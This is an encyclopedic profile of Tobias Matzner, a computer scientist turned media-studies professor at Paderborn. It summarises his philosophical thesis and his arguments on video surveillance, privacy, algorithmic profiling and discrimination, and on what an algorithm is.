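# Tobias Matzner: from computer science and philosophy to media studies at Paderborn

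## How did a computer scientist become a professor of media studies?

Tobias Matzner is a German scholar who writes on the ethics and politics of digital technology. He is a professor at Paderborn University's Institute of Media Studies, but his first degree was in computer science and his doctorate in philosophy. His publications cover surveillance, privacy, discrimination by automated systems, the nature of algorithms and, since about 2021, when people should trust AI systems or ask them for explanations.

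Most of Matzner's arguments depend on his training in both computer science and philosophy. The technical side covers algorithms and machine learning. Textbooks usually define an algorithm as a general procedure for solving a class of problems in defined steps, such as a method for putting any list of names into alphabetical order, though Matzner's own account is wider. In machine learning, programmers fit a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. The philosophical side concerns the people whom such software sorts, watches or advises. Much thinking about technology begins with the liberal subject, the ideal of an independent, rational individual who decides for themselves. When a website's operators ask for consent to a privacy policy, for example, they assume that each user reads the terms, weighs them and chooses alone. Matzner considers the liberal subject a bad starting point,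 for reasons that go back to his doctoral thesis on Hannah Arendt and Ludwig Wittgenstein, which has nothing to do with computers.

### Two technical papers

Matzner studied computer science and philosophy in Karlsruhe, Rome and Berlin and finished in 2006 with a diploma in computer science, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) biographical note *Dr. Tobias Matzner*.

While still a student, Matzner co-wrote a workshop paper on measuring the web, *Data Stream Computation for Monitoring Statistics of Massive Webgraphs* (Matzner, Buriol and colleagues, 2005). It treats the web as a graph, in which every page is a point and every link an arrow from one page to another. Such a graph can be too large for a computer's main memory. Streaming algorithms avoid this problem by reading the links one after another and keeping only a small running summary. They can estimate, for instance,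 how many different pages the links point to.

Matzner wrote the second paper, "Any-World Access to OWL from Prolog", with the computer scientist Pascal Hitzler. It appeared in 2007 in the proceedings of the German AI conference and was about letting Prolog programs use knowledge in OWL form. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a formal language for describing the concepts of a field and the relations between them, so that software can draw inferences from them. Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and logical rules. Combining the two is complicated because they treat missing information differently. In Prolog, a statement that the program cannot prove normally counts as false, whereas in OWL it stays open. The "any-world" of the title presumably refers to that difference.

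Paderborn University's list of his 67 publications includes nothing similar after that. The next entries, from 2009 and 2012, are contributions to the International Wittgenstein Symposium, one on morals and one on how normality and exclusion depend on each other. But he had already published a short piece titled "Kleine Chance für Subjekte?" ("A small chance for subjects?") in 2006, the year of his diploma, so he did not simply drop one field and take up another.

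### Vita variabilis

He received his doctorate in philosophy from KIT in 2012, according to the page *Tobias Matzner* from ZKM, the Centre for Art and Media in Karlsruhe. His thesis was published in 2013 as *Vita variabilis*, with a subtitle that translates as "agents and their world after Hannah Arendt and Ludwig Wittgenstein". In it, Matzner examines how settled ways of acting and believing change, and how people can change them on purpose. He calls the deliberate kind of change politicisation. People make a political matter of something that morality, tradition, institutions or science had governed before, or that nobody had thought could be changed, and the reverse process is depoliticisation.

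Matzner takes from Wittgenstein the idea that every practice relies on certainties. *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein's last work, is a collection of notes on statements that hardly anyone has occasion to doubt, such as that the earth existed long before one's own birth. A historian who checks the date of a letter does not first check whether there was a world in 1820, and if she did, she could not check anything. People pick up such certainties by taking part in what others do, not by weighing evidence. Together they form a world-picture (*Weltbild*). Wittgenstein compared it to a river in which some convictions harden into the bed while others flow over it, and the bed itself can shift over time.

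Matzner extends this picture to ethical judgements. According to Holme's (2016) review of *Vita variabilis*, Matzner also stresses that the world-picture exists only in practices, which mostly confirm it but occasionally unsettle it, so it serves as a foundation even though it keeps changing. He finds Wittgenstein lacking an account of politics, in which people deliberately act together to change that foundation, and turns to Arendt for one.

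Matzner's title echoes *Vita activa*, the German title of Arendt's *The Human Condition*. In that book, Arendt divided active life into labour, which keeps bodies alive; work, which produces lasting things; and action, in which people speak and act in front of one another. Action presupposes plurality, her term for the fact that each person is distinct and becomes who they are among others. She distinguished *what* a person is, meaning qualities that others can share, such as being an engineer, a woman or a foreigner, from *who* that person is. The who is unique and shows only in action, before other people who see it and respond. For anyone who starts from plurality, the ideal of the liberal subject has the order wrong, because it begins with a finished individual and adds relations to others afterwards.

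Matzner does not take Arendt over unchanged. He reads labour, work and action as ways of relating to other people and to one's surroundings, so that the same task can count as one or another depending on how someone does it. And he objects that Arendt's view of nature is essentialist, which is to say that she gives nature a fixed character apart from anything people do. Wittgenstein supplies the repair. All three activities now relate to one and the same world-picture:

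- In labour, people meet the firm parts of the world-picture only as compulsion and necessity.
- In work, they use the firm parts as means for making something new.
- In action, they are active where convictions are fluid as well.

This scheme still includes necessity, because people rely on something firm whatever they do. Arendt treated nature as firm and the human world as changeable, but here the line between the firm and the changeable lies elsewhere and can move.

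Gender and skin colour are his examples of things that some people have taken for plain nature and others have turned into political questions. Holme finds this the most productive part of the book. A society can reduce people to their "what", such as their sex or residence status, and so keep them out of the public settings in which their "who" could appear. Those people can respond by making the "what" itself the issue. Matzner develops this through a study of migrant women who do care work in the European Union. They live between several world-pictures, so they can notice assumptions of the dominant one that are invisible to those at home in it, an idea that draws on Arendt's figure of the "conscious pariah". But on his account, politicisation succeeds only when parts of the world change and the new way of living gets a secure place.

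The same concepts also provide a theory of power. A world-picture gives some people power *to* do things by making certain ways of speaking and acting intelligible. It has power *over* others, whose identities or forms of life do not fit and who find it hard even to appear as what they are. This theory extends easily to databases and profiles, which also define what people are.

Holme doubts that Arendt's concept of nature is essentialist, since labour is the activity in which people come up against nature, and she thinks Matzner needed to work more closely with the texts to show that it is. She also finds his own concept of nature vague. If nature stands for the stable ground of a world-picture, religion or science could too, and it is unclear what makes nature special. According to the publisher's blurb, Matzner is close to the poststructuralists Michel Foucault and Judith Butler but avoids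 the relativism for which critics often blame them. Holme replies that these thinkers do not deny that something firm may exist outside the world-picture; they doubt only that one can say anything about it without relying on a world-picture again. She notes that Matzner never discusses whether the problem of relativism exists. He also does not systematically work out how politicisation can do without universal reasons, although he says his whole theory serves to show this.

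The points about nature are good, but little in his later work depends on them. To analyse a surveillance system, he needs only the more modest claim that practices rest on unspoken certainties and can also shift them. The missing account of reasons is a more serious problem. Someone who criticises a technology without appealing to universal principles should be able to tell people with a different world-picture why the criticism concerns them. Matzner evidently knew he was giving something up, since he called a 2015 chapter "Ethik ohne Garantien" (ethics without guarantees).

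### Tübingen and New York

After the doctorate he worked at the International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) at the University of Tübingen. He first studied security technology there, in particular pattern recognition, the automatic detection of faces, objects or suspicious behaviour in data such as camera footage. With Michael Nagenborg and Heiner Koch he argued for "security ethics" as a new branch of applied ethics. With Koch and others he wrote on smart CCTV, including a 2015 practical guide to "intelligent" video surveillance by ten authors. A chapter from the same year, written with the Tübingen ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, examines the role of researchers on ethics and society who accompany a security project while engineers are building it.

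Matzner next turned to privacy. He belonged to the circle of the Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy and self-determination, and co-wrote its white papers on how users can protect their own data (2014), on the "hidden internet" (2015) and on public wireless networks (2017). Carsten Ochs and Murat Karaboga were regular co-authors. Most of his papers on surveillance and privacy date from his Tübingen years or shortly after. ZKM lists among his themes the search for a basis for the value of privacy outside liberal political thought, which applies his doctoral book's criticism of the liberal subject to a new field. He also coordinated a project on the internet and mental health with Jan Kalbitzer and Thorsten Quandt, funded by the Daimler and Benz Foundation. Two later essays seem to have come from this project, one on the medical language in debates about "media addiction"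 and the other on whether to judge media use as meaningful or as healthy.

In September 2016 he went to New York for a year on a Feodor Lynen fellowship, which the Humboldt Foundation gives to postdoctoral researchers from Germany to work abroad. His host in the philosophy department of the New School for Social Research was Alice Crary, who has written on Wittgenstein and on ethics.

### Two chairs in Paderborn

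From New York he moved to a chair in Media, Algorithms and Society at Paderborn. Sources differ on when he started. Internet Policy Review dates the professorship from 2017, while the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? dates it from 2018. The earlier year fits the other dates a little better, though 2018 remains possible. A one-year fellowship from September 2016 would have ended just in time for the winter semester of 2017, and the post was already open, since an old Paderborn University staff page lists Stefan Höltgen as substitute professor from October 2016.

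He has since changed chairs within the institute. In early 2021 Paderborn University advertised a new professorship in "Kulturen der Digitalität / Digital Humanities", with applications due by March 8. The Science Media Center, a German service that puts journalists in touch with experts, now lists Matzner as professor of Kulturen der Digitalität, and Paderborn University calls the unit Digital Cultures/Digital Humanities in English. Marcus Burkhardt has held Matzner's old chair since the winter semester of 2024/25, according to CRC 1187 "Media of Cooperation", the research centre in Siegen where Burkhardt had worked. So Matzner must have moved between spring 2021 and autumn 2024. A Paderborn University report does not include him in its list of the faculty's newly appointed professors from October 2022 to October 2023, but this doesn't rule out a move in that period, because such a list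 may well leave out people who were already there.

The advertisement closely matched his career. The university wanted someone who worked between cultural studies, media studies and technology, who could both apply and critically examine digital research methods, and whose research would connect with topics in computer science. Digital humanities usually means using computational methods to study texts, images, music and other cultural material. The new chair also covers the wider question of how digital technology affects culture.

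Matzner came to media studies from computer science, and he has written that a background in several subjects is common in the field, even among younger scholars like himself. His essay for *Methoden der Medienwissenschaft Teil III* (2020), part of a running debate about method in the field's main German journal, describes media studies as already a kind of alliance. Many of its members, he wrote, come from other disciplines, partly because their work is no longer recognised there. He drew on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, for whom "studies" such as gender studies or media studies depend on the connections they can open up rather than on disciplinary purity. Some colleagues tied quantitative methods closely to neoliberal politics, but Matzner did not reject these methods, replying that it took quantitative research to expose price discrimination and racist advertising online.

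In the same essay, he reflects on the interdisciplinary projects he had joined, sometimes under the label "philosophy" and sometimes under "computer science". He concluded that people overrate how much a discipline's methods and identity matter for success. He had the same trouble explaining himself to others under both labels. He attributed it to partners' wrong ideas about one's work (he was not sure whether a wrong idea or none at all did more harm), the conventions of other fields, and the habit of joining a consortium mainly to get funding for what one wanted to do anyway. This is one person's experience, but few people have worked on such projects under both labels.

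He was more upbeat when he talked to students on Paderborn University's *All Day Research* podcast. He explained that computer science has to translate whatever exists in the world into a mathematical formalism, because machines can process nothing else. "Seen quite abstractly, philosophy is also a translation process", he said, but it translates into systems of concepts that help people understand something better. He also said that AI had brought about an empirical turn in computer science. He probably meant that developers of machine learning have to test a trained model to find out what it does, whereas earlier programmers could hope to work it out from the rules they had written. The comparison with translation also hints at where his criticism of technology will start, since a translator has to decide what to leave out.

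His co-authors at Paderborn reflect his mix of fields. He has written with Christian Schulz on social media feeds and with Birte de Gruisbourne on digital teaching and the ethics of care. He has also written on algorithmic profiling with Monique Mann, who is based abroad. Since 2021 much of his work has come out of TRR 318, a research centre on explainable AI, where he often works with the philosopher Suzana Alpsancar and the psychologists Ingrid Scharlau and Heike Buhl. He has drawn on Hannah Arendt throughout his work, including in chapters on privacy in French (2018) and German (2019). He and the philosopher Maria Robaszkiewicz edited *Hannah Arendt: Challenges of Plurality*, which Philosophie.ch dates to 2022 and lists in a series on women in the history of philosophy and the sciences.

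His current staff page at Paderborn University lists four courses: an introduction to media ethics and media criticism; a class on media, politics and the public sphere; an overview of digital humanities; and "Digital und Humanities", about how disciplines work together.

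## What did he argue about surveillance, privacy and discrimination?

Matzner's work on surveillance began with cameras. From 2010 to 2013 the German research ministry funded MuViT, a project in which ethicists, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists at four universities worked alongside engineers who were developing software to recognise behaviour in video footage. The ethicists were at Matzner's centre in Tübingen. He later moved on to data in general, but kept objecting that people who want to make such technology acceptable tend to rely on an individual, such as the operator who makes the final decision or the user who consents, and that this asks too much of the individual.

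### The operator's last word

*Intelligente Videoüberwachung* (Koch, Held and colleagues, 2015), the project's practical guide, which Matzner co-wrote, describes a typical case. The market square of a large city is known for drug dealing at night, and attackers have hurt passers-by there. The city wants cameras on nearly every corner of the square, with software that detects fights, people lying on the ground and movements typical of a drug deal. Whenever the software detects one of these, a human operator looks at the scene and, if necessary, alerts the nearest patrol.

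In *The model gap* (2016, first published online in 2013), Matzner explains why this isn't safe enough, even though the software only points things out and a person decides. He uses the term "model gap" for the difference between how a person and a pattern-recognition system assess the same situation.

On the market square, the software first evens out contrast and lighting. It then discards most of the picture and keeps a few features that its designers chose, such as how many pixels of similar colour lie close together. Many systems analyse only the parts of the image that change and treat the rest as background. From these features the software assembles objects, follows them from frame to frame, identifies which are people, and sorts their gestures and paths into activities. If its developers trained it on examples, it classifies a scene as a fight when it resembles the clips that somebody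 labelled as fights.

Suppose two friends greet each other with a shove and a bear hug, and the alarm goes off. The software and the operator differ in which aspects of the world they take into account. The software detects limbs and paths, while the operator also sees the laughing faces and knows that a football match has just ended. They also differ in how they process these aspects. The software measures similarity to its examples, while the operator asks what the two men are up to. People often buy the system because of the first difference. The second is hard to notice because the same word describes both results.

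Matzner worries most about words that can be used either to describe or to judge. A statistical system raises an alarm when something is unusual, which is a description. In the control room, "unusual" easily becomes "suspicious", a judgement about how people should behave. Koch and colleagues give the example of software that classes an unusual gait as potentially dangerous, so that people with walking disabilities are treated as a security risk. The engineers interviewed for the project disagreed about what they were detecting. Some treated criminal behaviour as a constant that a computer could learn to recognise, while others thought it depended so much on culture and situation that a computer would capture very little of it.

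According to Matzner, future research will not close the gap, because it is the central feature of such systems. This is only half convincing. A machine that judged exactly as a person does would still be useful, since it could watch a hundred screens without getting tired. Newer models that can describe a scene in ordinary sentences also use far more information than the pixel features of 2013, so the gap has narrowed at the first level. But they still arrive at the word "fight" differently from the operator, who can't see how they do it.

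The rule that a human has the last word assumes that the human judges independently. Matzner rejects this assumption for two reasons. First, operator and software form a "hybrid system" whose parts nobody can assess separately. On the square, the operator looks at the two friends because an alarm has signalled a fight, and she may never look at scenes that set off no alarm. If the system adapts to its surroundings, even the staff may not know what triggered the alarm. Second, giving the operator additional ways to judge can create new ethical problems. If she relies on clothing or skin colour, for instance, she brings back the prejudice that researchers had already found among staff in ordinary CCTV control rooms.

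When the guide came out, no German public authority was using such systems, but police in Mannheim have since tested one that directs operators' attention to relevant scenes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 keeps the rule that a human has the last word. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and adds that the people in charge must be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. Lehle and Kaesmayr use research on automation to reach a conclusion similar to Matzner's, that oversight is not enough by itself if it depends on operators' vigilance, because vigilance declines. Matzner's argument goes further, since even an alert operator can take "unusual" to mean "suspicious".

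Engineers have also tried to build safeguards into the cameras. *Privacy Respecting Video Surveillance*, from Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute that develops this technology, concedes that smart cameras intrude on people in more ways and allow new kinds of misuse. A system could, for example, blur everyone until an alarm goes off. That would protect most people on the square, but not the man with the limp. Matzner, Koch and their colleague Julia Krumm discussed the ethical and legal problems of such privacy enhancements in a 2013 article.

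### Other people's data

The usual defence of privacy is that people should control information about themselves. In Germany this is a constitutional right, "informational self-determination", which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised in 1983. The Datenschutzkonferenz (2020), the joint body of the German data protection authorities, applies this right to cameras, which record when people were somewhere, how they looked and who was with them, although most of those people have given no reason to be recorded. A great advantage of an individual right is that someone can go to court over it. The judges of 1983 also feared that people who expect to be recorded might stay away from a demonstration, which would harm democracy as a whole as well as the individuals.

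Matzner (2014), in *Why privacy is not enough privacy in the context of “ubiquitous computing*, considers this position under the best possible conditions. He assumes that the technology works and that everyone is fully informed and decides by advanced standards of privacy. He still finds that people can infringe the privacy of others, because of big data and ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday things). Langheinrich (2009), in *Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing*, imagines a fridge that orders milk before it runs out and looks for supermarket coupons.

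In an invented example of the argument, an insurer's customers agree to share data from their fitness watches. The insurer compares these with other records and finds that people who live in certain streets and shop late at night have more heart trouble. A new applicant has never worn such a watch and would never share her medical data. But she has to give her address, and the supermarket sells data from its loyalty cards, so the insurer charges her a higher premium. She kept control of her medical data, but the insurer could still estimate her risk with a model built from other people's data, which didn't require her consent. Matzner extends the point to people about whom nobody has collected any data. For example, where nearly everyone has an online profile, having none can look odd.

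He also tests a more social theory of privacy, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity". Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. The theory explains a lot that individual control does not, but it too concerns whether a particular flow of information is proper. The customers with the watches broke no norm of their setting, yet the applicant was still worse off.

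Matzner concludes that society has to deal with such threats politically. Data protection law already requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, and he proposes limiting the kind of data they collect as well as the amount.

Matzner argued that control over one's own data is not sufficient protection. A defender of individual control could answer that the applicant's privacy is intact, because the insurer learned no fact about her heart and instead treated her unfairly on the basis of a guess. This objection is reasonable, and Matzner's later turn to discrimination law comes close to accepting it, but it does not show that control over one's own data is enough.

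He made similar arguments in his work for the Forum Privatheit. In "Do-It-Yourself Data Protection" (2016), he, Philipp Masur, Carsten Ochs and Thilo von Pape argued that individuals can't protect their data effectively alone and should not have to bear that responsibility. Paderborn University also lists a 2017 chapter on whether people have a right to offline alternatives. "Privacy" (2019), an encyclopedic article with Ochs, surveys how digital networks have strained the idea of privacy as an individual matter and how more social accounts could replace it. In the essays on privacy he wrote alone, he started from Arendt's concept of plurality.

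By 2014 he had also begun to doubt whether "surveillance" was the right word for the problem. Matzner (2014) pointed out in *Surveillance as critical paradigm for "big data"?* that big data can lead to unjust insurance or a paternalistic drug policy without anyone being spied on. He suggested asking which actions the new uses of data make possible or impossible, and who has power and a say in them.

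### How data make a suspect

In "Beyond Data as Representation" (2016), Matzner argued that surveillance data help to make people into what the data describe. He drew on the philosophical idea of performative speech, which brings something about by saying it, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. He thought that most critics, in asking whether the data described people correctly, took too much for granted, as if a person already belonged to a category and the data only had to match it.

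Matzner (2017), in *Opening Black Boxes is Not Enough*, develops the idea using Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, a history of the prison and similar institutions. Foucault distinguished the convict, who has committed a particular crime, from the delinquent. To deal with delinquents, officials collected information on their upbringing, social position and psychology, and with files on many such lives they could compare them. Certain kinds of life then came to look criminal even before any crime or without one.

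Matzner argues that data-based surveillance takes this further and creates the suspect, someone whose life shows a certain pattern. Whether this person will do anything is almost secondary. The pattern has no meaning until somebody has collected and arranged a great deal of data, including data about ordinary people for comparison. Nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and that becomes a reason to collect more. Matzner mentions an IBM proposal to assess refugees using sources as varied as casualty lists, phone calls and parking tickets.

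People then act on the result. Some American police forces had software that gave the subject of an emergency call a threat score before officers arrived. It drew on arrest reports as well as property records and social media posts, most of which had nothing to do with crime. The score could affect whether the police called in a negotiator or got ready to shoot. Someone with a high score had to deal with officers who expected him to be dangerous, whatever he had been like before they arrived.

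The effects are very unequal. Airlines planned a "checkpoint of the future" that would score passengers before they reached the airport and send only the riskiest through the full, slow inspection. A study that Matzner co-wrote found that the airlines mainly wanted to spare their valuable customers inconvenience while keeping security at its existing level. Travellers who volunteer their data for a faster lane also help define what a normal traveller looks like, and others then get stopped because they don't fit that profile.

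Matzner thinks it is useful to inspect algorithms for bias, but wrong to conclude that we only need a better, unbiased algorithm. Reporters at ProPublica, for example, compared the risk scores of American defendants with what happened in the following years and found that the errors differed between black and white people. Engineers can use such evidence to rebalance the training data or adjust the model until the error rates match, which could keep someone from staying in jail because of a wrong score. But an inspector needs a standard to compare the scores with, and Matzner sees none for suspicion, because the knowledge of what a suspect looks like comes from the same data and algorithms. He would rather ask whether there should be numerically determined suspects at all, and who gains power over the people concerned.

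He overstates this slightly. ProPublica did have a standard, which was whether defendants faced new charges. But new charges depend partly on where the police look, so earlier suspicion has already shaped the standard. His claim fits terrorism much better, because attacks are rare and officials who turn someone away at a border never find out what would have happened. It is less clear how deeply a score changes the person who receives it, because Matzner works mostly from press reports, plans and theory, not from interviews with people such systems had flagged.

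European law has since begun to address his question of whether certain systems should exist. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities screening air passengers' data may not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. However, the ban exempts software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime, which again leaves much to the operator.

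### Disadvantage without a protected group

In the insurance example, the applicant's complaint was really about unfair treatment. Matzner and Monique Mann took up this side of the problem in *Challenging algorithmic profiling* (Mann and Matzner, 2019). They ask whether discrimination law can help where data protection does not. They use the term "algorithmic profiling" for finding correlations in data and using them to assign a person to a group.

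Mann and Matzner begin with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers information about an identifiable person, but a company can build a profile from anonymous data and apply it to someone else. Lawyers also disagree on whether a conclusion that software draws about a person counts as that person's data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing and with legal or similarly serious effects. It also has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions allowed by law. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed a new "right to reasonable inferences" to close some of these gaps. Mann and Matzner reply that this doesn't specifically deal with discrimination, because a reasonable inference can still put people at an unfair disadvantage.

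Discrimination law looks promising because it addresses outcomes, however they came about. But it usually protects people on listed grounds such as sex, race or religion, and software can disadvantage people without using those grounds directly. It can use proxies, which are harmless-looking data that predict a protected characteristic. In a case they take from earlier research, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because of her neighbourhood. The decision depends on her neighbours' race, which has shaped the area's profile, and not on her own, so she may find it hard to claim that the bank discriminated against her.

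Emergent discrimination is even further removed from the list. A system might consistently disadvantage people who combine a certain browsing history, a certain make of computer and a taste for certain bands. No law names this group, and it doesn't match any recognisable social group. Its members don't know they belong to it, so they can hardly organise or compare their experiences.

Mann and Matzner argue that the ban on discrimination reflects the idea that we may be better off not treating groups differently, even where they really do differ. A society can forbid an insurer to charge by ethnicity, for example, even if the insurer is right that one ethnic group has more accidents. Making a profile more accurate therefore does not make it fair. Mann and Matzner are answering the objection that a working system only picks up real statistical differences, so anyone it gets wrong is the victim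 of an individual error. They reply that discrimination was never mainly about errors.

*Differences That Make a Difference* presents a more sceptical view that statistical discrimination is not new and that profiling is a universal feature of human thinking. That is true, and Mann and Matzner say that every algorithmic judgement could count as discriminatory in a very basic sense. To tell the harmful cases from the rest, they suggest looking at power. If profiling regularly singles out the same travellers for extra screening, they lose time, but they also come under suspicion *as travellers*, and their friendships or family ties may start to look like threats.

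Mann and Matzner draw on intersectionality for remedies. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced this approach in 1989, showing that black women can suffer a kind of discrimination that neither black men nor white women experience, and that courts miss it when they examine race and sex separately. Emergent groups are even more specific, and discrimination against them is equally hard to prove with statistics. Mann and Matzner therefore want everyone to be able to challenge a profile and seek redress, whether or not they belong to a protected group. They point to Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which ends its list of grounds with the open phrase "other status". They argue that anti-discrimination officers should work for equality in general more than for particular groups, and that the people affected should have a say in design. They also want legislators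 to decide which data profiling may use and which actions may follow from it. Finally, they ask who remains invisible under existing safeguards, with migrants and asylum seekers at data-driven borders as their main example.

Article 14 is weaker than it seems. It applies only together with another right in the Convention, and it binds states, so it reaches a private lender or insurer only indirectly. Its open list also leaves unclear which of the countless groups that software creates deserve protection. In a 2022 article, Wachter proposed that the law should intervene when people cannot know, understand or control the traits by which a system sorts them, because such traits then work much like the ones people are born with. This test is more definite than asking about power, but it would also cover many trivial cases.

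Data protection law has also become a little stronger. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against the narrow reading of Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's automatic score counts as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it, even though a bank employee formally decides on the loan.

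## What does he think an algorithm is?

Matzner argued that a smart camera's operator and software form one hybrid system. If so, it is hard to say what the algorithm itself does, or even what belongs to it. He proposed a general answer in the article *Algorithms as complementary abstractions* (Matzner, 2024; first published online in 2022), then developed it at book length in *Algorithms* (Matzner, 2023).

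People in different fields mean different things by "algorithm". The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie pointed out in *Keyword* (2016) that an algorithm is often quite simple to a software engineer and hopelessly complex to the public. He thought social scientists were quicker to announce the effects of algorithms than to explain what they were.

Matzner thinks that scholars make two opposite mistakes. Some treat "the algorithm" as a general force in society. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy uses "algorithmic governmentality" for a way of governing people through statistical profiles, without addressing them or their reasons. Because the idea applies equally to border controls, advertising and credit, it explains little about how any of these systems works. Other scholars break the algorithm down entirely into the human decisions behind it. The anthropologist Nick Seaver wrote that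 anyone who presses on an algorithmic decision "will find many human ones". On this view, to understand why a bank refused a loan, one would study the analysts who picked the variables and the managers who set the cut-off. This is more exact, but it no longer explains why a loan score and a news feed raise similar political problems. Both examples are in Matzner's book, according to Lukas Griessl's review, *Matzner Tobias (2023) Algorithms* (2025).

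The division is a little simplified, since Seaver has also written about algorithms as culture, a broader subject than their components. But Matzner needs the contrast because he wants to connect detailed studies of particular technologies with general political concerns, and each habit leaves out one of the two.

### Sorting cards

Matzner thinks an algorithm is a relation between something abstract and something concrete. The sorting of punch cards, one of his historical cases, illustrates this.

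In the first half of the twentieth century, many offices kept records on cards, one for each employee or invoice, with digits punched as holes in numbered columns. A sorting machine read one column at a time and dropped each card into the pocket for its digit. To order the cards by a three-digit department number, a clerk sorted them by the last digit, stacked the contents of the pockets in order, and repeated this for the middle digit and then the first. After three passes the deck was in order, however many cards it contained.

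The procedure is abstract because it works equally well for wages, census returns or library books. But using it requires cards, columns, pockets and someone to carry the stacks. Matzner therefore calls it a "complementary" abstraction, meaning that it exists only together with concrete elements that complete it. The procedure also changes these elements. To use the machine, an office had to number its departments, design forms with fixed columns and train people to punch holes.

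Matzner holds that the cards or computer chips that carry out a procedure are part of what an algorithm is. In the usual textbook view, the algorithm is the procedure alone. Griessl reports that Matzner connects the card machines with efficiency in administration and accounting, which is also an abstract idea. Managers could pursue efficiency in many ways, and the machines led them to count and sort whatever fitted into a column.

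The book's other historical sketches cover cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, and the mathematics of the 1930s, when logicians wanted to know which problems a fixed procedure could solve. To find out, they first had to define "procedure" exactly. Alan Turing did so by imagining a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper and reducing the work to steps that a machine could perform. Even this abstract definition started from a concrete kind of work, which fits Matzner's claim that algorithms have been relational from the beginning.

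### Radical situatedness

Matzner holds that concrete elements help to make an algorithm what it is, so the algorithm changes when they change. He calls this radical situatedness. In his view, an algorithm has no single, fixed definition, because what it is depends on the situation and the elements it is related to. For instance, a face recognition system is a large consumer of electricity in relation to a data centre, and a collection of labelled photographs in relation to the people who took or appear in them.

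He develops the idea through a close reading of Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist. Barad starts from Niels Bohr's account of quantum experiments. According to Bohr, an experiment can precisely determine an electron's position or its momentum, but not both, because the two measurements need arrangements that exclude each other. Barad concludes that the electron had neither property before the measurement. The experimental arrangement draws a boundary between the object and the instruments that observe it, and the object has definite properties only within that arrangement. Barad calls drawing such a boundary a "cut".

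Bohr gave the simpler example of a man feeling his way through a dark room with a stick. If he grips it firmly, he feels the floor at its far end, and the stick works like part of his arm. If he holds it loosely, he feels the stick itself, which becomes the object.

Matzner applies this to research on algorithms. Someone who studies a program's code draws a boundary that excludes its users, while someone who studies the users may overlook the code. The computer scientist Paul Dourish, whom Matzner cites, had already asked what scholars notice and miss when they make the algorithm their object of study. Matzner adds that the object itself is different in each case.

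The title of his theoretical chapter, "from ontological to radical situatedness", indicates that he also departs from Barad. An ontology is a general account of what exists, and in Barad's, everything comes about through such cuts. Matzner apparently doesn't want another theory that holds everywhere. He reads Barad together with Foucault, Butler and Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist who argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and he describes the algorithm as a "research perspective". This makes his version more usable, because a researcher can examine energy use today and training data tomorrow. But the researcher also has to justify where they draw the boundary, since they have much more choice about it than in Barad's physics, where the apparatus settles it.

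### What an originality score measures

One of Matzner's examples is the relation between an essay's originality score and "the neoliberal university", meaning a university run like a business, with competition and performance figures. He also cites an article by Lucas Introna on how software governs academic writing. The way plagiarism software typically works shows how the score and this type of university could be connected.

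Suppose a student hands in an essay of 2,000 words. The program cuts it into overlapping strings of, say, eight words, turns each string into a number and looks for the same numbers in an index of other texts. If 360 of the words lie in matching strings, the essay is 18 percent similar to existing texts, or 82 percent "original". The result depends heavily on the string length the programmers choose. A student who copies a page and changes every eighth word produces no eight-word matches, but if the strings are only three words long, even a common phrase like "on the other" counts as a match.

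The score also depends on the data. A typical index contains web pages, journal articles and essays that earlier students submitted. An essay copied from an unscanned book, or translated from a language that the index barely covers, counts as original. The software often adds the new essay to its index, so the students it checks also contribute to its data.

A lecturer then has to decide what 18 percent means, because properly marked quotations and the bibliography can match too. Some departments set a threshold. Students who can check their drafts may reword sentences until the number falls, and so learn to write for the program. Someone writing in a second language who stays close to the sources' wording to avoid mistakes can get a worse score than a fluent writer who rephrases the same ideas.

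In a university with large classes, few lecturers know how their students normally write. A score produced in the same way for everyone is attractive there, and it is easier to defend in an appeal than a lecturer's hunch. The relation Matzner has in mind runs both ways, since the university gives the score its purpose and the score makes it easier to teach large classes without knowing the students.

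The example supports radical situatedness better than it supports the link to the neoliberal university. A small college with generous staffing could use the same program to teach first-year students how to quote, and the score would then be feedback on a draft instead of evidence for a disciplinary hearing. Chatbots have changed what the score means again, though the code may be the same. An essay written by a chatbot usually matches no source and can be rated highly original, so a good score is now much weaker evidence of who wrote the essay.

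### The book and a review of it

Routledge published *Algorithms: Technology, Culture, Politics* in October 2023. The first part sets out the relational approach, the historical sketches and the argument with Barad. The second part has chapters on material conditions, code, data, subjects and humans. The earlier article had covered materiality, data, code and interfaces, so the book's largest addition is about people. According to the publisher's description, its "subjects" include users, programmers and "data doubles", which are versions of people assembled from their records.

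High-frequency trading, one of the book's examples, shows why he cares about technical detail. Trading firms use programs that react to a price change in one city by buying or selling in another. A program makes money only if its order arrives before its rivals' orders, so the length of a cable can decide whether a strategy works. Firms have built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and the exchanges near New York because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre. An analyst who looked only at the code, or spoke only of "algorithmic capitalism", would overlook the towers and so could not explain why one firm profits and another with the same code does not.

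Griessl finds the book hard to read but rewarding, and welcomes that it starts from the idea that algorithms are not neutral, where many others end with it. He thinks the case studies are worth reading on their own and credits them to Matzner's training in both computer science and philosophy. He notes that generative chatbots get only a brief mention towards the end because of when the book was published. The publisher's description, however, advertises large language models such as GPT among the examples.

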